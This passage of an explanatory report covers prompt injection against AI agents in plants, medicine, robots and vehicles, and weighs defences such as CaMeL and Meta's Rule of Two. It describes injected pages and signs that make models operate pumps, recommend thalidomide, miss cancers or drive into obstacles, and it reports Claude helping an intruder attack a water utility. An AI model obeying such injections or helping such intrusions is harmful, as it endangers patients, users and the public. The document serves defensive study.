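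A harmful command may still fail. The PLC can reject a value outside its programmed range, or an operator can respond to an alarm. Many hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors and controller. It shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit, regardless of the main control system's commands. Some protections, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure, use no software.

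These barriers prevent accidents better than they prevent disruption. In a hypothetical case, one hijack in 100 produces a dangerous command, and the safety system fails to act on one such command in 1,000. One hijack in 100,000 causes an accident, but almost one in 100 causes a shutdown, which could leave a town without water. This calculation assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the safety system. If the same agent or stolen password gives access to both the plant's controls and its safety system, the attacker can disable the safety system before sending the command, and the accident rate could approach one in 100.

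### A simulated pump and six language models

In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet tested the shortest of these routes in November 2025, after someone else had described a similar scenario. The test agent could fetch web pages and read files. An MCP server also let it list, read and change values in a simulated SCADA system, including a pump's on-off switch, a flow rate, a tank level and an alarm.

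The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page that contained an invisible payload. With each of six models, the agent read the page and then switched on the pump, which the user had not requested. The same payload worked on Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different payload, and GPT-5 took the most effort.

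The agent's only safeguards were an instruction in its system prompt to prefer safe, read-only commands and a warning in the description of the tool for changing values that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. No software outside the model enforced either one. The agent ran every tool call without checking permissions or asking the user, and the mock-up accepted the change.

The experiment shows that an injected page could get each model to operate the pump, but not how often, because Veganmosfet reports no success rates and adapted the payloads until they worked. The simulation is also little help in judging the consequences, because it listed a flow of 12.4 while the pump was off and so seems to have stored numbers without modelling the water. In a real plant, starting a pump at the wrong time might do nothing, overfill a tank or damage the pump, depending on what else was happening.

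Veganmosfet modelled the simulated connection on an existing MCP server and copied its warning about real equipment. Software for connecting agents to SCADA systems therefore exists, though that doesn't show that any working plant uses it. Veganmosfet advises plants to remove the tools that change values and to block such changes in the SCADA system as well. The agent could then report that the pump was off but could not switch it on.

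### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They name prompt injection as an example of a security risk specific to AI, and say the possible results of such risks include lost availability, danger to people or equipment, financial loss and compromise of the plant's network. They don't give prompt injection its own section or report any incidents of it, so the guidance is evidence that the agencies take the risk seriously, but not that attacks on plants are common.

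The agencies' strongest warning is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They cite reliability, since a model can invent a plausible but false answer. Prompt injection is a further reason, because an attacker can try to choose both the error and its timing, while an accidental error may happen at a harmless moment.

Much of the other advice would keep AI from controlling equipment directly. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the business network, through one-way transfers where necessary, and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. This would block the attack on veganmosfet's pump, but the AI could still give engineers bad advice. If a contractor's note in a maintenance log contains a payload, the note may leave the plant with the rest of the data, and an engineer may later act on the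 agent's false summary.

For that reason, the people who receive the advice need a way to check it. The agencies recommend putting an AI system's advice through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They also suggest training staff to compare its output with other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear. An injection that alters the agent's summary of a pump does not change the pump's gauge, so an engineer who looks at the gauge can catch the error. However, the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it.

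They are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice. They advise plants to limit such control unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which a person must intervene. If the AI's output falls outside safe operating limits, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Safety procedures should also explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

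A hijacked agent might not cross those thresholds. Switching on a pump is a normal command, and a setting can be within the permitted range but wrong for current conditions. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so an investigator could later tell whether the agent or an operator had started the pump.

The guidance is voluntary. Companies including BP, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks contributed to it. Its main worked example is a cautious one, a system that predicts when an industrial generator will fail and recommends maintenance.

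### Attacks on utilities by people using AI

Attackers have used AI against industrial systems without hijacking anyone's agent. In January 2026, an intruder broke into the business network of the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility as part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files, and the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

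According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools for it, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected. While exploring the network, Claude found a server that passed data between the plant and the business network. It identified the server as a valuable target, although the intruder had not set out to attack operational technology. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder entered the plant's control systems.

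Claude was working for the intruder, so this was not prompt injection. But if the utility had connected its own agent to that server, an injected instruction could have made the agent use access the intruder lacked.

Dragos also reports that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems. That finding concerns AI that attackers use as a tool, so it is only indirect evidence about hijacked agents.

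The second case involves direct attacks on controllers. Five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued a warning on 19 August 2026, according to SC Media. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers who search the internet for exposed or poorly protected Siemens controllers. They use AI to write scripts that can read and change a controller's memory and programs, and they disguise the scripts as monitoring tools.

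The agencies believe the attackers are probably exploring targets and preparing to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Tom's Hardware reports a separate CISA warning that Iranian attackers were targeting internet-facing controllers, particularly those made by Rockwell Automation and Allen-Bradley. The reports don't mention a hijacked agent at the plant in either campaign, and an attacker who can connect to a controller over the internet doesn't need one.

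No confirmed case of physical disruption by prompt injection has come to light, perhaps partly because scanning for an exposed controller is simpler than writing a payload, getting a utility's agent to read it and hoping that the agent has access to the plant. If utilities take their controllers off the internet, as the agencies urge, attackers will have more reason to target agents.

The targets in the Siemens warning also include the company's F-series safety controllers, which are among the systems that might stop a hijacked agent. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list interference with safety interlocks and emergency shutdown systems among the possible results. A plant cannot rely on its safety controllers as a separate barrier if they are accessible from the same network as everything else.

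Small utilities may struggle to fix this. John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, told SC Media about a Midwestern water utility with 900 employees and one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the controllers. That person would presumably have to supervise any AI agent too.

### Dangerous medical advice

In medicine, an injection can cause physical harm without controlling any device, because a patient may follow the model's advice. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated conversations between patients and language models.

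The researchers wrote 12 scenarios. In the milder ones, the attacker wanted the model to recommend red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes. In the worst, the attacker wanted it to recommend a drug such as thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. The researchers added hidden instructions to the patient's third message and checked whether the model's next recommendation was unsafe. For the more dangerous drugs, the instructions included invented studies or guidelines.

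The main test ran each of three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) through every scenario three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and four of the 108 without one. The recommendation persisted to the final turn in 75 of the injected conversations. Only Claude 3 Haiku resisted any of the attacks, including all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide.

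The paper reports 33 successes in 36 conversations, or 91.7%, for scenarios with the highest level of harm. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 conversations. The only failures among them were Claude 3 Haiku's three refusals to recommend thalidomide. The correct figure would be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, which the paper gives for the next level down.

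In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on more capable models. The attack succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended the drug without a prompt injection. Five runs per model are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and a test of one drug can't show how the models would handle others.

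The attack route in this second test was also unusual. Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that altered the first message before it reached the model. An attacker who had installed such code could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. They did not test text hidden in web pages or medical records.

The conversations also included no doctor or pharmacist, who might stop a thalidomide prescription. A patient can buy ginseng without consulting anyone, so the milder scenarios may pose a more realistic danger, especially if the patient takes ginseng instead of an effective treatment. The injection succeeded in all 45 conversations where it promoted ginseng alone.

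### Cancers that models reported as healthy tissue

A hospital may also use a model to interpret images, which can contain injected text. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose models on 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of melanoma.

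The researchers made 594 attacks containing instructions to describe the organ as healthy. They put the instructions in the text prompt, in the image, or in another image shown just before it. Some text in the images was tiny or had very low contrast, so a doctor might overlook it.

| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
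| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The injections greatly increased the number of missed cancers, but these models were already poor at the task, as the first column shows. Even the best model missed 17% of the cancers without any attack, although the researchers had chosen images that looked highly suspicious. Because every image contained a cancer, the study could not measure how often a model would report cancer in a healthy patient.

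Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with scans before they reach a hospital, since hospitals often receive them from outside providers, sometimes on a disc. The attacker might do this to harm a particular patient or to blackmail the hospital.

The harm to that patient would depend on how the hospital used the model. A radiologist who examined the scan independently would have a good chance of seeing the tumour. If the hospital used the model to decide which scans radiologists read first, the altered scan might wait in the queue for days. The study tested models from 2024 on single images, without a radiologist, so it cannot show how often either would happen.

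### Printed signs that redirect robots and vehicles

A robot that plans its actions with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, may treat writing in front of its camera as an instruction. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this with printed notes on a table. The models were supposed to pick up a piece of fruit and put it in a blue basket. The researchers used twenty different notes to try to change the item or the basket.

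Across 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note, "Have a nice day!", never caused the same errors. These rates are less precise than the number of trials suggests, because the researchers repeated each combination of note, scene and command ten times, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. There were only 180 different attack tests per model.

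Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the control system or a safety procedure succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. Ordinary labels for the baskets never worked. Some attacks were easier when the user gave the robot a full sorting rule. Notes that tried to replace the rule always failed when the user had only named a basket, but succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini when the user had given the full rule.

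In almost every successful attack, the model mentioned the note in its explanation, so it had read and followed the note. Covering all text in the image beforehand stopped every attack, but this would be a poor solution for a pharmacy robot, which has to read medicine labels.

Samarakoon and colleagues used photographs of a real workspace and did not move a robot arm. Their worst measured outcome was an item in the wrong basket. The paper illustrates a note that would make an arm extend fully and endanger someone nearby, but it was not among the 20 notes they tested.

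In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that came closer to causing a physical accident. They placed an obstacle in front of a small robotic car, so that its model should have ordered it to stop, and added a printed sign meant to make it continue. The table gives the share of cases in which the model ordered the car forward.

| Sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 17.4% |
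| On the vehicle ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

These signs took much more preparation than a handwritten note. The researchers used software to search for effective words and colours, testing candidates on the target model. In a related test with simulated drone landings, the best wording fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time in plain black and white, and 72.75% of the time once the researchers had also adjusted the sign's appearance. An attacker would need to know roughly what the vehicle was doing and be able to query the same model.

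GPT-4o sometimes identified a possible collision but still ordered the car forward because of the sign. The experiment measured these orders, so it doesn't show whether a separate collision sensor would have stopped the car before it crashed.

Burbano and colleagues also ran a complete landing in a flight simulator, with a clear roof next to one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there declared it safe. This test is more realistic than one on single images because the view changed as the drone moved, though the roofs and drone were still virtual.

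*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also took its attack out of the simulator, and reports success rates above 80% for the models it tested on a small vehicle. The text was placed one to five metres away and had to be larger to work from further off. A car at speed would need to read a sign from much further away than five metres.

Speech can also carry an attack. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a Chaos Computer Club event, presented a takeover of a commercial humanoid robot made by Unitree. The speakers got past the restrictions on its built-in agent with a direct injection of one spoken or typed sentence, and from there they gained the highest level of access.

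In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) made robots stop or disrupted their work by inserting short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into the robots' audio input. The attack relied on the model responding to warnings as intended, so it did not need to bypass the model's safety training. The harm depends on what the robot is doing. Stopping a warehouse robot may only delay a delivery, but stopping a robot that is carrying a patient could endanger the patient. Training the model to ignore such phrases could also make it ignore a real warning from someone in the robot's way.

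## Evidence on measures that limit the damage

The owner of an agent can reduce the expected loss from prompt injection by making hijacks rarer or less damaging. Model training and filters on incoming text make hijacks rarer. Narrow permissions, short-lived tokens, restricted outbound traffic and separate accounts limit the damage a hijack can do. So do confirmation boxes for sensitive actions and independent checks in the system that receives the agent's request. Brodt and colleagues criticise research on defences for concentrating on injection and jailbreaking, the first two of their seven attack stages, and argue for defences at all seven.

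*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a way to test containment without a successful attack. The test inserts a harmful tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had obeyed injected instructions, and checks whether software outside the model blocks it. In interactive use, the software's limits lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points.

### Nine defences against an attacker that learns

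*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets in a system prompt. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt containing an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An attacking agent, also running on Gemini, sent it ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, the attacker rewrote its five best messages and tried new approaches from a library of more than 40. The researchers switched off Gemini's own safety filters to isolate the effect of the added defences.

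One early message asked for a script that compared configurations and stored the full prompt in a variable, but it extracted only a fragment of the instructions. The attacker then asked for a script to check whether redaction had worked, which provided a pretext for including the real secrets, and the leak score rose from 0.10 to 0.95 out of 1.

| Defence | Round in which the leak score reached 0.9 |
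|---|---|
| None | Within 9 |
| Filter on incoming messages (fixed patterns plus a model) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Higher stated priority for the system prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | Not in 500 (highest score 0.10) |
| Output filter | Not in 500 |
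| Everything combined | Not in 500 |

Short tests were misleading. After 25 rounds, the worst leak had scored only 0.05 despite着 rules at the start and end of the prompt.

The output filter is a fixed rule that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks past it in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000. The scoring also searched for exact text, so if the model had written the token in Base64, the reply would have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which Guan had exploited to get tokens past GitHub's scanner. The experiment shows that a fixed rule keeps blocking a known string whatever an attacker writes, but it doesn't rule out leaks in another form.

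Their conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs qualifying. Each of these defences failed alone, but when they were combined, without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None of those replies contained a complete secret in plain text, since that would have scored 0.30 and the highest score was 0.10.

All the attacks were direct injections, and the model had no tools to misuse. An output filter that detects a password would not detect a payment to the wrong supplier. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, but one of their main recommendations requires no product. They recommend holding the password in a separate service, so that the model never sees it and can't reveal it.

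*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against indirect injection. The attacker rewrote its payloads knowing only whether earlier ones had worked. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five defences almost completely stopped fixed attacks. Of these, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to what the user's request needs, also held against the adapted attacks. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

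Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required instead of naming an action. A restriction based on the user's request gives little protection when the request permits almost anything.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, stops untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

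1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs Bob's address, the interpreter asks a second, quarantined model to find it in the notes. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
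4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the address inherits its restrictions.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If it can't establish that the recipient is trusted, it can ask the user or refuse.

An instruction in the notes to delete all the user's files has no effect because the program has no line that deletes files. An instruction to replace Bob's address with the attacker's is more dangerous because the quarantined model might follow it. That attack would have worked on the two-model design Willison proposed in 2023, and CaMeL adds the labels and the policy check to stop it. Its designers call the labels capabilities. As in Hardy's remedy for the compiler, permission depends on both the particular object and the program using it.

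"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" claims that CaMeL gives strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration, but not that it solves prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. The quarantined model can also still be wrong. If a user only wants a summary of some notes, a payload in them could make the summary false without triggering a forbidden tool call.

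### What CaMeL costs and where it can still fail

Reports of CaMeL's effect on task completion conflict. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an agent with CaMeL as performing comparably to one without it on the AgentDojo test set. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

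The SecureClaw team was testing a rival to its own system and had to adapt CaMeL's code, so its figure for CaMeL may be too low. CaMeL also takes care to set up. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planning model needs a full description of what each tool returns, because it must write the program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can work out the structure from the result. Even so, a system that finishes 30% of tasks would be hard to sell to an office, even if it were secure.

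Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the labelling. Suppose a program sets a public variable, "rich", to true and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that change and the variable keeps its public label. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. Exploiting this is difficult because an attacker would have to get the planning model to write such a program, and that model doesn't read the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread. On the banking tasks, it performed about as well as CaMeL without policy checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

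CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. For example, if a firm requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, the software looks for any path through the plan that skips the approval and reports it to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. This could protect workflow state, where harm often comes from a missing step rather than a forbidden one.

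Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to write the plan without seeing what will appear there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the model write a branch for each situation it predicted. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a step but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, an advert could imitate a cookie notice, and the agent would click on it because the plan included a branch for closing such notices.

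In a later paper, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report that such attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the two-model design. When the planning model also set limits in advance on the sites and values each branch could use, the rate fell to zero. The agent kept 97% of its performance on ordinary tasks, measured against the original two-model design rather than an unrestricted agent. The test counted an attack as successful only if it broke the limits, so the zero excludes any harm that the limits allowed.

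### Meta's Rule of Two

Few owners could build CaMeL themselves, but Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to decide what an agent may do without supervision. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
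- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent has to be supervised by a person or through another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The owner could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without real private data. To restrict C, the owner could let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

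Each choice has weaknesses. A trusted sender can pass on a payload if an attacker has hijacked the sender's assistant, as in Radware's test of an attack that could spread by email. Meta also suggests limiting requests to web addresses from trusted sources, but Radware got around a similar OpenAI rule by supplying a list of ready-made addresses. Starting a new session clears the context, but not a long-term memory that the attacker has altered.

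Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two doesn't cover less serious results, such as misinformation in an answer, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Meta also recommends the older principle of giving each program only the access it needs. The Rule of Two can't replace that principle, because it treats access to one private folder and access to a whole company's files as the same property.

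### Better training and the risk that remains

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that developers should plan for prompt injection as a permanent risk. He contrasted it with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and websites now rarely have the flaw. Language models have no equivalent fix, so he expects another wave of breaches if companies add AI to most of their applications without designing for the risk.

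He recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model. He also passes on a rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, once Ana's assistant had read a stranger's email, it could do only what the stranger could do. That would protect her calendar but stop the assistant from replying to her friends in the same session. CaMeL is less restrictive because it labels each piece of data separately.

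Developers can cite falling success rates. In the test Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts on Claude Code failed, and in Gray Swan's competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded far less often than those on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep and colleagues tested three models without added defences, and all of them eventually revealed all three secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. However, each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude may have taken longer to reveal the secrets partly because it was a weaker attacker.

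Training probably explains some of these differences, but none of the tests compared the same model with and without the training. A finished product such as Claude Code may also have other protections.

These results are compatible with David C's argument, which includes training among the ways to make attacks harder and holds that some risk will remain. The two conflict only if a developer treats a low success rate as a reason to remove other limits. Even if training cut the success rate from 2% to 0.2%, an attacker making 500 independent tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A $200 spending limit would stay the same however many tries the attacker made.

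### Which part of the loss each measure changes

The invented firm had two hijacks a month. Most cost $50, but one in 1,000 cost $1 million, so the expected loss was about $25,200 a year. If better training cut the success rate tenfold, that would fall to about $2,500. If narrower permissions instead limited the worst loss to $10,000, the average hijack would cost about $60 and the expected loss would be about $1,400 a year. With both measures, it would be about $140.

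Narrower permissions do slightly better in this example only because rare, very large losses make up most of the total. If every hijack cost $50, the $10,000 limit would save nothing, while better training would still prevent nine hijacks in ten.

| Measure | What it changes in the calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Share of items with a payload that reach the model | New wording |
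| Model training | Success rate per payload | A persistent attacker |
| CaMeL | Success rate, and the actions a payload can influence | False data that the policy allows |
| Narrow permissions and spending limits | Largest loss from one hijack | Harm within the limits |
| Short-lived tokens | How long a thief can use a stolen token | A theft completed before the token expires |
| Restricted outbound traffic | Loss from data theft | Sabotage, or theft through a permitted channel |
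| Separate accounts | Loss per hijack, and spread to other agents | Harm within the account the agent uses |
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | Share of hijacks that lead to those actions | A user who approves without reading |
| Independent check in the receiving system | Share of false requests that it carries out | A false request that looks valid |

Several of these measures work better together. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) permits email, a hijacked agent can still send confidential data in a plausible message. A check on where the data came from could stop that message without blocking all email.

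### Approval fatigue and what each owner can manage

Confirmation boxes work only if people read them. In the earlier example, a personal user could expect one hijack every 208 years. If her assistant asked for approval 200 times a month, she would see about 500,000 genuine requests for each malicious one, so she would have little reason to read the next box carefully. Willison points out that even careful people make such mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Neither Willison nor Meta reports how often people approve requests carelessly, so their accounts can't be used to calculate how much protection a confirmation box provides.

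Users are more likely to notice something wrong if an agent asks for confirmation only before unusual payments or permanent deletions, rather than before every action. The confirmation prompt also has to show the actual recipient and amount, since a hijacked agent could write a reassuring description.

A personal user can give an assistant a card with a low limit, keep it out of the password manager and have it browse without access to her logged-in accounts. These choices take minutes and require no knowledge of prompt injection, but they make the assistant less useful, because it can't book a flight costing more than the card's limit or deal with a bill behind a login. Most people can't be expected to write detailed policies, since even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds Amazon's cloud permission system hard to understand.

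A firm can pay specialists to write policies and give each agent its own account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder is authorised to take. A payment system should therefore check the payee and amount even when the agent's login is genuine. The firm also has to check that the agent remains useful. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely leaked data in CredLeakBench's inbox test, but it left 88.3% of the legitimate login requests undone. Employees who find the approved agent too restricted may install their own.

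A plant operator can accept the most inconvenience, because a wrong command may injure someone. If the operator gives the agent no tool for changing settings, engineers have to enter every change themselves, which takes longer. The plant still needs its safety systems, since an engineer can approve bad advice as easily as Ana can approve a bad payment.

### What the owner can recover

After a hijack, the owner should stop the agent before repairing anything, or it may read the malicious text again. The owner also needs to keep a copy of that text and the agent's records. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes and every tool call. A firm can set up this logging in advance, but a personal user usually depends on the history the vendor keeps.

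Ana would first disconnect the assistant from her accounts and change her email password. She should then delete any planted memories, ask her bank to refund any card payments she didn't make, and warn her contacts about messages she didn't send.

A firm may have to replace stolen tokens, rebuild altered software and correct records that resulted from a false approval. It has more to repair than Ana does, but also more resources, and short-lived tokens and regular backups make the repairs easier.

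A plant may have to run manually while engineers reload controller programs from trusted copies and compare settings with instrument readings. They can replace a damaged pump and may be able to restore the water supply within hours, but they can't reverse a death or a permanent injury.

Copied private data also can't be recovered, because the owner can't verify that a thief has deleted every copy. Some information loses its value with time, such as a profit figure that the company will publish next week, but a diagnosis or a private photograph can harm someone years later. After the theft, the owner can warn the people affected and watch for fraud or blackmail, but only limits set before the hijack on what the agent could read or send could have kept the data private.
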